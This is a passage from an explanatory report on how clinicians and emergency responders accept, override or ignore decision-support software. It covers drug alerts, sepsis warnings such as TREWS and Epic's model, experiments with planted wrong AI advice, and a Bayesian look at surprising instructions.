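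The nurse study offers only weak evidence about time pressure. Participants who had 45 seconds per case accepted 51% of wrong recommendations, compared with 49% for those without a limit, but the two groups saw different cases. Rosbach and colleagues cite research outside medicine in which time pressure sometimes increased reliance on automation and sometimes reduced it. Being in a hurry may therefore not make an emergency crew more likely to accept wrong advice.

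### Why clinicians catch some errors and miss others

Errors probably differ most in how visible they are, and one more experiment helps test this because its errors were almost invisible. Yesil (2026), in *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts*, reports a study from the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in which 20 emergency doctors and trauma surgeons at four German hospitals each read four research summaries written by GPT-5. Half of the summaries contained false claims with plausible explanations. The doctors rated the true and false summaries similarly for accuracy (3.15 and 2.88, a difference that could be due to chance). They said they would act on 31 of the 40 true summaries and 23 of the 40 false ones.

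A high rejection rate for wrong advice may only mean that people reject all advice. A fairer measure is the share of wrong advice they reject minus the share of correct advice they reject.

| | Rejected wrong advice | Rejected correct advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme doses, Imperial simulation | 83% | 29% | 54 points |
| Diagnoses and recommendations, Choudhury and colleagues | 50% | 16% | 34 points |
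| Research summaries, reported by Yesil | 43% | 23% | 20 points |

The difference is largest for extreme doses and smallest for the false summaries, as expected if visibility matters. General suspicion also explains part of the Imperial result, since those doctors rejected much of the safe advice too. The comparison is rough because the participants and tasks differed and a "safe" dose was not necessarily the best one. With only 80 ratings, the difference for the summaries could also be due to chance.

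How easily clinicians notice an error also depends on their expertise. A tenfold overdose conflicts with a figure that every intensive care doctor knows, but a wrong BI-RADS category may look odd only to someone who has read thousands of mammograms. That would explain why experience helped the radiologists. Experienced pathologists likewise relied less on the AI, and in an exploratory analysis by Choudhury and colleagues, trust in wrong advice fell more among participants with more than ten years' experience.

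Another possible explanation is that people resist bad advice better if they have already committed to an answer. The Imperial doctors had prescribed a dose before the AI's recommendation appeared, so they had something to compare it with. Vinas and colleagues point out that the label came first in their experiments. Participants in Choudhury's study saw the patient and the recommendation on the same screen.

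The pathology study is only weak evidence against this explanation. Its experts gave their own estimates first and were still influenced, but they had done so two weeks earlier, and few people would remember 20 percentages for that long. The estimates therefore gave them little protection, though they did give the researchers a baseline. None of these experiments varied only the order of answer and advice, so the benefit of committing first remains plausible but unproven. Any benefit must also depend on knowledge. A doctor asked to predict how an invented patient would respond to an invented drug could only have guessed, and would have had little reason to trust that guess over a confident label. Even so, a large proportion of the doctors interviewed for *Nothing works without the doctor* said they preferred to complete their own assessment first and then use the system's recommendation to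 question it.

Sánchez hypothesises that clinicians are more likely to accept wrong advice when it is harder to check. A doctor can look at a suspicious spot that software marks on a scan, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez says nobody has tested this hypothesis directly, but some evidence supports it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to software as its output becomes harder to verify. An exploratory analysis by Choudhury and colleagues also found that the drop in trust for wrong advice was smaller in cases that participants considered difficult.

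However, clinicians can miss errors even when they have the means to check. The doctors in Pakistan had reference sources and an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, more than many emergency doctors get, but the planted errors still lowered their scores. The radiologists had the mammogram in front of them. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, doctors saw every outcome they needed, but the screen didn't keep a tally, so they would have had to remember which patients they had treated and what label each one had. People are more likely to check advice when something has already made them doubt it, so a plausible error can go unnoticed even when it would be easy to check.

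## How often do hospital staff override software, and are they right to?

Hospital computers record how often staff override an alert, but someone has to review the patient's record to judge whether an override was right. In the experiments with planted errors, the researchers already knew which advice was wrong because they had written it.

### Drug-safety alerts

Most of this evidence concerns prescribing. When a doctor enters a prescription, the software checks it against the patient's allergies, other medicines, age and kidney function, and interrupts with an alert if it finds a conflict. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert, often after choosing a reason from a menu. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. *Exploring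 Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, estimates that doctors override 79.8% of alerts about interactions between two drugs (95% confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7).

The 2020 review includes a study by Nanji and colleagues of outpatient prescribing from 2009 to 2011. Physicians, pharmacists and nurses judged the overrides for each type of alert. The last column of the table is a rough estimate based on the other two.

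| Subject of the alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Share of all alerts wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 48% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60.2% | 12% | 53% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts almost equally often, but they were usually right about the allergies and usually wrong about the kidneys.

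Allergy alerts are often false because the record lists an allergy to a drug that the patient has since taken safely. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how such alerts can make overriding a habit, so that doctors also dismiss the true ones. Overriding a kidney alert is harder to justify, because when the kidneys are failing, a drug can build up over several days while the patient looks no different.

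Judgements about whether overrides are appropriate vary a great deal. Poly and colleagues' review includes two studies of interaction alerts in intensive care that both began in the summer of 2016. Doctors overrode about 92% of the alerts in the first study and 87% in the second, yet 82% of the overrides were rated appropriate in the first and none in the second. The doctors are unlikely to have differed that much. The studies probably had different standards for an acceptable override, although the review doesn't give the second study's criteria.

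A common reason for overriding an alert is "will monitor". Most of these overrides will look sensible if the judges take the doctor's word, but many won't if the judges require a blood test in the record. Pairs of judges within a study usually agreed closely (kappa values of 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement), but two people can apply the same checklist consistently even if the checklist is wrong. Across the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues collected, the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranges from 3.2% to over 90%, too wide a range to support any general claim about whether doctors are right.

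Another way to judge an override is to check whether the alert was useful. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* compared 382 alerts, of 20 types that doctors often overrode, with patients' records. Only 7.3%, or about 28, were clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen these types because they expected them to be poor, so the figure doesn't apply to drug alerts in general. They also noticed that many doctors cancelled an order after an alert and then entered it again. The researchers counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override, but a log of first responses would have recorded the doctor as following the advice.

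Some alerts are plainly broken, and staff are right to override them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that tells hospital doctors to verify a patient's home medicines. It appears if a doctor opens the form before the pharmacist has finished with it. Another, meant for admissions, appears by accident when an outpatient clinician opens the record.

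Alerts can also be more specific to the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about common painkillers in the ibuprofen family, for patients whose genes make them break these drugs down slowly. Doctors accepted 63% of the alerts overall and 72 of 75 in the emergency department. They overrode 60% of alerts when the patient had a previous prescription for such a drug, but only 4% (37 of 949) when the patient did not.

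Another of the most common reasons for overriding alerts in the 2020 review is that the patient has tolerated the drug before. That is a very good reason to ignore an allergy alert, but a weaker one when the drug is a painkiller that the body clears slowly, because stomach bleeding or kidney damage may appear only after longer use.

It is less clear how much harm wrong overrides do. Five of the 23 studies in the review by Poly and colleagues looked for harm, and all five reported more adverse drug effects with inappropriate overrides. Some of that difference could arise because people who take many drugs trigger more alerts and also have more side effects. These findings also don't show that the alerts make patients safer overall. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a review of research up to the end of 2024, describes the effect of interaction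 alerts on patients as unproven.

### Alert fatigue and how to recognise it

Alert fatigue is the usual explanation for high override rates, and the number of alerts makes it plausible. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that about 5.1 million prescribed medications generated 4.4 million alerts in two Saudi hospitals. Inpatient orders produced more than three alerts per drug. Staff overrode 95% of all alerts, and 37.7% had no recorded reason for the override.

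Reviewers assessed 307 of the Saudi alerts and found that staff wrongly overrode allergy alerts more often than any other type. The result for the American outpatients was the opposite. Alert fatigue could explain the difference if the Saudi staff had stopped reading most alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research by Ancker and colleagues in which clinicians paid less attention to each alert when they received more alerts per patient visit, which fits this explanation.

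A high override rate is not the same as alert fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition of alert fatigue, which was the number of alerts. Only three reported whether overrides were appropriate.

Ray and colleagues argue that a tired doctor who no longer reads alerts would override every type at a similar rate. If the rates differ between types, the doctor is probably still reading them and may be misjudging some. A hospital can reduce fatigue by removing unimportant alerts. But if doctors underestimate a particular danger, removing alerts won't help and may remove warnings about real dangers. The hospital would do better to make clear how severe that danger is.

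The outpatient figures suggest that misjudgement explains some of the overrides. Doctors overrode 60% of interaction alerts but only 29% of duplicate-drug alerts, so they can't have been dismissing everything automatically. But they overrode allergy, age and kidney alerts at nearly equal rates, which fatigue could explain. To distinguish misjudgement from fatigue, Ray and colleagues recommend measuring how often staff respond appropriately when an alert is new, then looking for a sustained fall in that rate. A hospital would need to judge responses from the start, which is far more work than counting overrides.

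Override rates also depend on how a hospital has set up its software. Infusion pumps warn a nurse who programs a dose outside the limits in the hospital's drug library. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (2026) found that hospitals with similar rates of library use had very different alert and override rates. The hospitals probably set different limits. If a hospital's limits are too narrow, its nurses will often see warnings about ordinary doses and be right to override them.

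### Two warnings for sepsis

Sepsis alerts are closer to emergency instructions because the response, usually antibiotics, has to come within hours. The two best-known American systems have had very different receptions. One is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins. The other is the sepsis model that Epic, the health-records company, supplied to hospitals around the world.

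The figures for TREWS come from two years of data from five hospitals, summarised in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. The figures for Epic's model come from two sources. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports a validation by outside researchers, and *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports how staff at one large health system responded in 2023.

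| | TREWS | Epic's sepsis model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 82% | 33% |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 38% of those evaluated | 12% |
| Staff response | 89% evaluated | 13% acknowledged |

A doctor using TREWS would therefore see between one and two false alerts for every true one, compared with about seven for Epic's model. The comparison is not exact, because the 38% depends on TREWS users confirming sepsis themselves and leaves out the alerts that nobody evaluated. Evaluating an alert also takes more effort than acknowledging one, so the gap in staff response may be larger than it looks.

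Epic's model was also often late. The commentary on the two systems reports that it identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but only 63% when researchers used data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% when they used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Part of the reason, according to Glauser (2025) in *The Potential and Peril of Artificial Intelligence in the Emergency Department*, is that the model had learned to treat antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, so it sometimes raised the alarm only after a doctor had ordered them.

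So staff who ignored this alert would usually have been right, either because the patient didn't have sepsis or because treatment had already started. But that doesn't mean they were good at telling which alerts mattered, since the 13% they acknowledged could have included nearly all the true alerts or been a random selection.

TREWS users evaluated far more alerts, roughly 28,000, but confirmed only about 10,700 of them. They evaluated 53% of all alerts within an hour and 73% within three hours, and they evaluated the rest later or not at all.

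A quick response appears to help patients. According to the 2025 intensive care review, a study of more than 590,000 hospital encounters found that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed, or about one fewer death for every 30 patients. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* reports that patients also received antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner.

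The software should not get credit for all of this. The research compared patients whose alerts got a prompt response with patients whose alerts did not, and patients were not randomly assigned to these groups. A ward too short of staff to answer an alert may be slow with everything else. Doctors may also respond faster when the case is clear and easier to treat. Statistical adjustment can reduce such differences, but researchers can't be sure it has removed them.

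A randomised trial in Thailand gives firmer evidence that a sepsis alert can change treatment, though the effect was smaller. It assigned groups of patients to either an emergency department alert or standard care. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under standard care. Only three of the 11 studies in that review measured how alerts affected care, rather than just how accurate they were.

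TREWS may have done better partly because its developers worked with nurses and intensive care doctors from the beginning, and because the version in these hospitals alerted staff only after a sign of organ dysfunction. Alerting later means less early warning but fewer false alarms, which may be worthwhile if staff would otherwise start ignoring the alerts. According to the commentary on the two systems, the difference should not be credited to a single cause, because their training data, definitions of sepsis and institutional support also differed.

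TREWS might not do as well elsewhere. Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues (2022), in *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock*, tried to transfer TREWScore, an earlier relative of TREWS, to a Dutch hospital and had trouble matching the patients, the input data and the definition of the outcome. The Leeds program for abdominal pain had similar problems decades earlier. Developers also revise their models, so a hospital can't assume that published results for either system describe the version it uses.

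### Advice in the emergency department

Emergency doctors tend to be wary of more alerts. Alister Martin, an emergency physician in Boston, told Glauser that closing the existing pop-ups was "like a sword fight". He wanted AI to summarize the patient's chart instead, because he has about three minutes to read it before he must start making decisions.

*Electronic Diagnostic Support in Emergency Physician Triage* reports interviews with emergency doctors who received diagnostic suggestions while assessing new arrivals. The suggestions came from a simulated automated system that a researcher operated by hand. The doctors were hesitant, partly because the lists of diagnoses did not suit triage. They disagreed about whether such a tool was for learners, but tended not to think they would benefit from it themselves. They also insisted on keeping its output out of the patient's record.

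These reactions don't show whether the doctors' own triage was better, and neither would a count of how often triage nurses agree with a program. To find out, researchers would have to check what happened to the patients on whom the nurse and the program disagreed. Even those outcomes can mislead, because patients the nurse rated as urgent will have been treated sooner.

Scans for blood clots in the lungs allow a more direct check. Suppose software estimates the risk from a patient's symptoms and advises against a scan when the risk is low. If the doctor orders one anyway, the scan will show whether there was a clot. If 100 scans ordered against the advice found five clots, and 100 scans that the software supported found 15, the overrides would have found clots only a third as often. But five patients would have had a dangerous clot that the advice would have missed, at least for a while.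 A fair test would also have to follow the patients whose doctors accepted the advice and ordered no scan, and count the clots that appeared later.

Even the effect of such software on the number of scans is uncertain. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, note that some emergency departments ordered significantly fewer CT scans after introducing decision support, while others saw no clear effect. It can also be hard to get newer tools into use with patients. Kerstin de Wit, a professor of emergency medicine in Canada, built one that flags people at risk of a lung clot and tested it on old records, but she told Glauser that her team had not found a hospital willing to connect it to live records.

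### Accurate advice that doctors stopped opening

Doctors can override advice only if they receive it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Nature Medicine* study of SHAKED, an emergency department tool that combines several large language models and that doctors increasingly left unopened. Researchers followed 1,138 patients for four weeks in two parallel units of one emergency department, and only one unit had the tool. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers recorded no adverse events.

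Even so, use fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. Within a shift, the odds that a doctor would open the tool fell by 28% with each additional hour (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). A doctor with a 60% chance of using it at the start of a shift would have about a 29% chance after four hours and a 10% chance after eight (3% to 25% across the confidence interval).

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue during shifts. This is a reasonable explanation of the hourly pattern, although doctors late in a shift may also be finishing work on patients whose main decisions they have already made. Fatigue doesn't explain the fall over four weeks, because doctors start each shift after some time off. Some of the early use may have been out of curiosity, or the doctors may have learned that the tool helped only with certain patients. They still used it selectively, with the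 odds of use about three times as high when they were consulting radiology.

On these results, busy doctors who skipped the tool probably lost little with most patients, though nobody can tell in advance which patients will be the exceptions. The advice was good by the reviewers' standard, but a "clinically appropriate" suggestion can be one the doctor had already thought of. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes faster with the tool, but that difference could be due to chance. The study was an early-stage evaluation and too small to show much about rare missed diagnoses, where a second opinion could be most useful.

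### Instructions that clinicians did follow

Clinicians have complied far more often with some hospital software that gave direct instructions. Morris, East and colleagues developed explicit computerised protocols for ventilators and insulin, and clinicians reportedly followed over 90% of the instructions. In an explicit protocol, the same measurements always lead to the same specific instruction, such as a new ventilator setting or insulin dose, so the nurse or doctor has nothing to interpret.

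One difference from the drug alerts was that local clinicians had agreed on the rules. Doctors could object to a step before it applied to a patient, whereas a drug alert may follow a rule that an outside supplier wrote. This agreement makes the compliance figure less surprising, because the instructions often matched what staff had already accepted as good practice.

Staff also entered the data at the bedside, so the instruction could be based on the patient's current condition, and the person receiving it knew where the numbers had come from. The instruction arrived when someone was ready to adjust the ventilator or the insulin, and did not interrupt another task. The Swedish dispatchers, who followed most of the advice they received, had also asked for it when they had to choose.

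Finally, clinicians could decline an instruction if they gave a reason. Radiologists already have to explain any disagreement with an automated reading of a chest X-ray, according to Shahar Shelly, the neurologist who developed SHAKED, in ynet's *בני אדם טועים יותר* (2026). The article was published in partnership with Rambam hospital in Israel. Having to give a reason makes a careless refusal slightly harder, though some people will follow a doubtful instruction just to avoid the extra work.

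The compliance rate cannot show which of these features mattered most, or whether the instructions were better than what the staff would have done alone. But the reasons for refusal are useful if someone reads them. If several nurses decline the same insulin dose because the patient's feeding has stopped, the people who maintain the protocol know to add a question about feeding.

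## Why do trained staff reject correct advice?

Most people who disregard software leave no record of their thinking, though a nurse who types in her reason for declining an insulin dose leaves some. Likely causes include the many false alerts dispatchers see, alert fatigue among hospital staff, and doctors' fear of legal blame. These cannot be the only causes, because in an anonymous online experiment with no alarms and no patients who could sue, dermatologists who had misjudged a skin lesion kept their answer nine times out of ten when an AI gave them the right one.

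### The AI label

Perhaps staff simply distrust machines. Experimenters test this by giving everyone the same advice and changing only the name of its source.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when it was labeled as AI advice, and they rated wrong advice about a full point lower than correct advice. The other doctors showed no significant preference for either source.

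However, the label did not significantly change anyone's diagnoses. Radiologists thought less of the AI's advice but seem to have used it about as much as a colleague's. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. The doctors also saw the advice together with the X-ray, so the experiment couldn't measure how much the advice changed their initial opinions.

The radiologists' prejudice had disappeared two years later, when Gaube's group repeated the test with 222 doctors and only correct advice in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023). According to the abstract, doctors rated the AI's advice higher, but the detailed results show practically identical ratings for the two sources. Radiologists were slightly more confident in a diagnosis when they believed an AI had suggested it. The reason for the difference between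 the two experiments is unclear, because the second left out wrong advice and opinions of AI may have changed in the meantime.

The public does react to the AI label, at least in what people say. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, ran two experiments in which 2,280 people read answers to questions on topics such as acid reflux and giving up smoking. ChatGPT had drafted every answer and a physician had edited it, but participants were told that the author was a doctor, an AI, or an AI whose work a doctor had checked. They judged the answers less reliable and less empathic when told an AI was involved, and adding that a doctor had checked its work did not help. In the second experiment, they were also slightly less willing to follow the advice. A random person from the doctor group would be more willing than a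 random person from the AI group about 59% of the time.

At the end, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly written the answers. About 19% of each group, doctor and AI, did so. Saving a link didn't commit them to using the service, but this is another case in which people rated AI lower without avoiding it.

The public's attitude to AI in medicine might influence staff. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated doctors who used AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathic, even if the doctor used it only for administration. They were also less willing to make an appointment with these doctors. A doctor who expects this reaction has a reason to ignore even accurate software in front of a patient, or to use it discreetly.

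### Confidence in one's own skill

Most people may start out favourable towards algorithms. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found across six experiments that laypeople followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The questions included estimates about an image and forecasts of which songs would be popular, but none were medical. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, and their accuracy suffered. According to NSI's summary of a talk by Logg, these professionals worked in national security.

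People may accept that a machine outperforms others without accepting that it outperforms them personally. Experts have more reason than novices to doubt that it does, and in several medical experiments they relied on AI less. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* describes a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Examiners disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of all cases. Experts were more confident than non-experts whether or not the AI was right, and the paper suggests that this confidence made them reluctant to accept the AI's advice.

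The most detailed evidence comes from a study of 223 dermatologists, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025). The dermatologists classified 24 images of skin lesions by setting a slider between 0 (definitely benign) and 100 (definitely malignant). They then saw the AI's rating on the same scale and could change their own. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate, but not which of its answers were wrong.

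The dermatologists' accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%. It would have been 79% if they had copied the AI every time. The table covers the cases in which only the dermatologist or only the AI was right at first.

| Dermatologist's first answer | AI's advice | Cases | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 became right (10%) |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 82 became wrong (14%) |

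The scoring probably explains why wrong advice seemed more persuasive. An answer between 41 and 60 counted as wrong for any lesion. A dermatologist who correctly put a malignant lesion at 65 would lose the point by moving to 58, while one who started at 30 had to go past 60 to gain it. Measured by weight of advice, the dermatologists relied slightly more on correct advice than on incorrect advice, but both averages were only about 0.1, which means they moved about a tenth of the way toward the advice.

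More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less, although their unaided answers were hardly better. Those with more than five years in the specialty scored 64.1% without the AI, compared with 63.5% for those with less.

Keeping one's own answer can be a sensible response to a mistaken belief about one's skill. Suppose a dermatologist thinks she is right 90% of the time, knows that the AI is right 80% of the time and assumes that their errors are unrelated. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong:

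chance that she is right = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 69%

Given those beliefs, she should usually keep her answer. But if she is right 64% of the time, as these dermatologists were, the same calculation gives her a 31% chance of being right, and she should usually switch. That is close to the table, where the dermatologist was right in 29% of cases. Küper and colleagues did not ask participants how accurate they thought they were, so overconfidence is a plausible but unproven explanation. The dermatologists may also have relied on a habit that is useful in the clinic, where they can feel a lesion and ask the patient whether it has grown, but that didn't help in this test.

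*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the well-known trial cited by Sánchez, which seems to show doctors failing to use even better advice. In late 2023, 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. They scored about the same with GPT-4 (76%) as without it (74%), while the model on its own scored 92%.

The trial is weak evidence about why doctors reject advice, because many of them may never have received the 92% answers. The doctors wrote their own questions, while Goh and colleagues refined the instructions for the model's solo runs over several attempts. The researchers suggest that this difference may explain the result. The scoring also awarded points for listing findings for and against each diagnosis, which a model can easily do at length. The model's score came from only three runs through six cases, so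 its estimated 16-point lead over the doctors without it could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 30 points. The model tested, GPT-4, is also now obsolete. The trial is still a useful warning that buying a capable model will not by itself improve diagnosis.

### One remembered mistake

A responder who has seen software make a bad mistake may not want its advice again. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Many then chose the human, even if they had seen the algorithm do better overall.

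This helps reconcile algorithm aversion with the results from Logg's group. People may think well of algorithms at first and expect them to be nearly perfect, and so judge the first error harshly. Even if software is right 95% of the time, a regular user has a 64% chance of seeing at least one error in the first 20 uses.

Some of this harshness is reasonable, because software that misreads a slipped heart electrode will probably misread the next one too, while a colleague can learn from the mistake. But that justifies people's distrust only in similar cases, and not their choice of a forecaster who they have seen do worse. It is also uncertain how well the finding applies to medicine, since learning of the AI's errors did not make nurses and doctors steadily more suspicious in the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues.

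### Surprising advice and missing reasons

People sometimes reject correct advice because of its content. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 American adults advice from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. All of it was accurate, but some contradicted common sense. One patient who wanted to lower their cholesterol read that full-fat dairy was fine as long as they ate fewer carbohydrates. Another, with chest discomfort, received advice on treating acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely.

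The human nurse was the most credible source, rated 3.5 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for the AI nurse and 3.2 for ChatGPT. Surprising advice was less credible whoever gave it, and the drop was larger for chest pain (0.48 points) than for diet (0.20). Responders may therefore resist any instruction that contradicts their training, and a machine's instruction starts with slightly less trust.

However, the surprising advice about chest pain was also reassuring. People may have resisted it because it seemed dangerous, not just because it was unexpected. That would be reasonable, since wrongly staying at home could kill the patient, while an unnecessary trip to hospital would take an evening and some money. The experiment had no emergency in which the surprising advice was to do more, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

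Clinicians often ask for the reasons behind advice, but in the prescribing experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, listing the patient data behind a recommended dose did not make doctors follow it more closely. The researchers suggest that the dose alone may have persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion, that the explanation may have been too basic, or that doctors may have formed an early habit of using or ignoring the explanation.

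In the second X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, internal medicine and emergency doctors diagnosed about six percentage points more cases correctly when the X-ray carried a mark showing where the suggested problem was. They also rated the advice higher. Radiologists did not benefit significantly. The mark may have helped where a list of influential variables did not because doctors can check a mark more directly, although the experiments also differed in their tasks and participants.

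### The wish to remain in control

A responder may want to make the final decision, whatever the advice. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies in which people chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm, with money depending on the result. People were more willing to use the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

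This is stronger evidence than an interview in which a doctor asks for control, because the participants could lose money by choosing badly. It also suggests that some refusals have little to do with accuracy, since being allowed to adjust a forecast slightly does not make the original more accurate. The evidence from medicine is less direct. The Swedish dispatchers and the clinicians who used the ventilator and insulin protocols had some control and usually complied, but their systems also differed from ordinary alerts in other ways.

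### What acute-care staff and patients say

For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments, and interviewed 11. Of those surveyed, 79% agreed that understanding how an AI reaches its output increases their trust, and 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. The scale had a neutral option and the average answer on reliability was slightly favourable, so the other 53% didn't necessarily consider AI unreliable.

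Darla and colleagues read the 32-point gap between these figures as a sign that trust depends on transparency. The gap is weak evidence for this, because the two questions cover different things. A respondent can value explanations and have no opinion on how reliable AI is, especially since 35 of the 57 had never used it in clinical practice.

Respondents trusted AI less for sicker patients. Three-quarters said they would trust it for a stable patient on a ward, 47% for a deteriorating patient, and 44% each for a critically ill patient and an emergency patient without a diagnosis. In a separate exercise about a patient with septic shock, however, five prescribers, including doctors, were sceptical of AI for routine first steps and more open to it for harder choices, such as which vasopressor to use. Perhaps clinicians distrust AI in a crisis in general but welcome its help with decisions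 they find difficult, though five people are too few to settle this.

In the interviews, one emergency physician said that vital signs contain "a lot of garbage", and a nurse worried about not knowing who had entered the original information. Ten of the 11 interviewees preferred a mock alert that let them opt in to the recommendation, and eight preferred one that did not mention AI. The alternatives differed in several features, so these preferences can't be attributed to any single feature. Some of the researchers also work on the trial whose software inspired the alerts.

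In *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine*, Durdova, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) report a 2023 survey of 497 members of the German public about software for tele-emergency physicians, who advise ambulance crews remotely. Average acceptance was 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 4, and would have been about 2.8 if the researchers had not removed 15 outliers, apparently all strong opponents. Respondents hoped for faster treatment and a second opinion that would catch mistakes. They had read that the physician would make every decision, so their moderate approval does not extend to software that instructs a paramedic directly.

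Neither survey measured whether people follow or refuse real advice, and the trust people report is a poor predictor of whether they will. Among the dermatologists, trust in the AI explained only about 6% of the variation in how much they relied on it. A hospital can learn what its staff want from a system by surveying them before buying it, but will have to watch them use the system to find out whether they reject good advice.

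### Which refusals are reasonable?

Responders have the best reason to refuse advice when they can see something the software can't detect. Suppose a program recommends urgent treatment because a patient's oxygen level has dropped to 78%, but the paramedic sees that the sensor has slipped off the patient's finger. The paramedic should fix the sensor first. The program's logic may be sound even though the reading is false, and the complaints about bad data in Atlanta suggest that false readings are not rare.

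Information about a patient justifies rejecting a program's advice only if it would change that advice. A paramedic shouldn't reject a dose because the patient is elderly, for example, if the program already allowed for age. The dermatologists in the experiment never had information that would justify a rejection, because they knew nothing about the patient beyond the image. But staff often can't tell what a program has taken into account, which is a good reason to display its inputs next to its recommendation.

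The severity of a patient's illness is a weaker reason for caution than the Atlanta clinicians' answers imply. Following a wrong instruction is more dangerous when the patient is critically ill, but so is ignoring a correct one. Better reasons are that these patients may differ from those on whom the developers tested the program, and that their condition can change faster than staff update the record. A nurse who has just remeasured the blood pressure has more recent information than a program using an hour-old reading.

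A responder's confidence is a good reason to reject advice only if it comes from success on similar cases whose results the responder knows. Many clinicians don't get those results. A dermatologist who removes a harmless mole will learn from the laboratory that it was harmless, but one who leaves a melanoma in place may never find out, because the patient may go to someone else.

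## When should a responder follow an instruction that looks wrong?

Suppose a paramedic is giving oxygen to a breathless man of 70, and her software displays an instruction to turn it down. This goes against most of what she has learned about breathless patients. The instruction may be based on a false reading from a loose sensor, or on an old diagnosis of chronic lung disease, which can make too much oxygen dangerous. She can't tell which, because the instruction would look the same in either case.

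She has to judge how likely a surprising instruction is to be right, and how likely is likely enough.

### The chance that a surprising instruction is right

Bayes' rule, which the Leeds program applied to abdominal pain, works here too. All the numbers in this example are invented. A system is right 95% of the time. To this paramedic, 2% of its right instructions look unusual, and so do 40% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 instructions she would see:

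| | Looks ordinary | Looks unusual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction is right | 931 | 19 | 950 |
| Instruction is wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |

chance that an unusual instruction is right = (0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.40) = 49%

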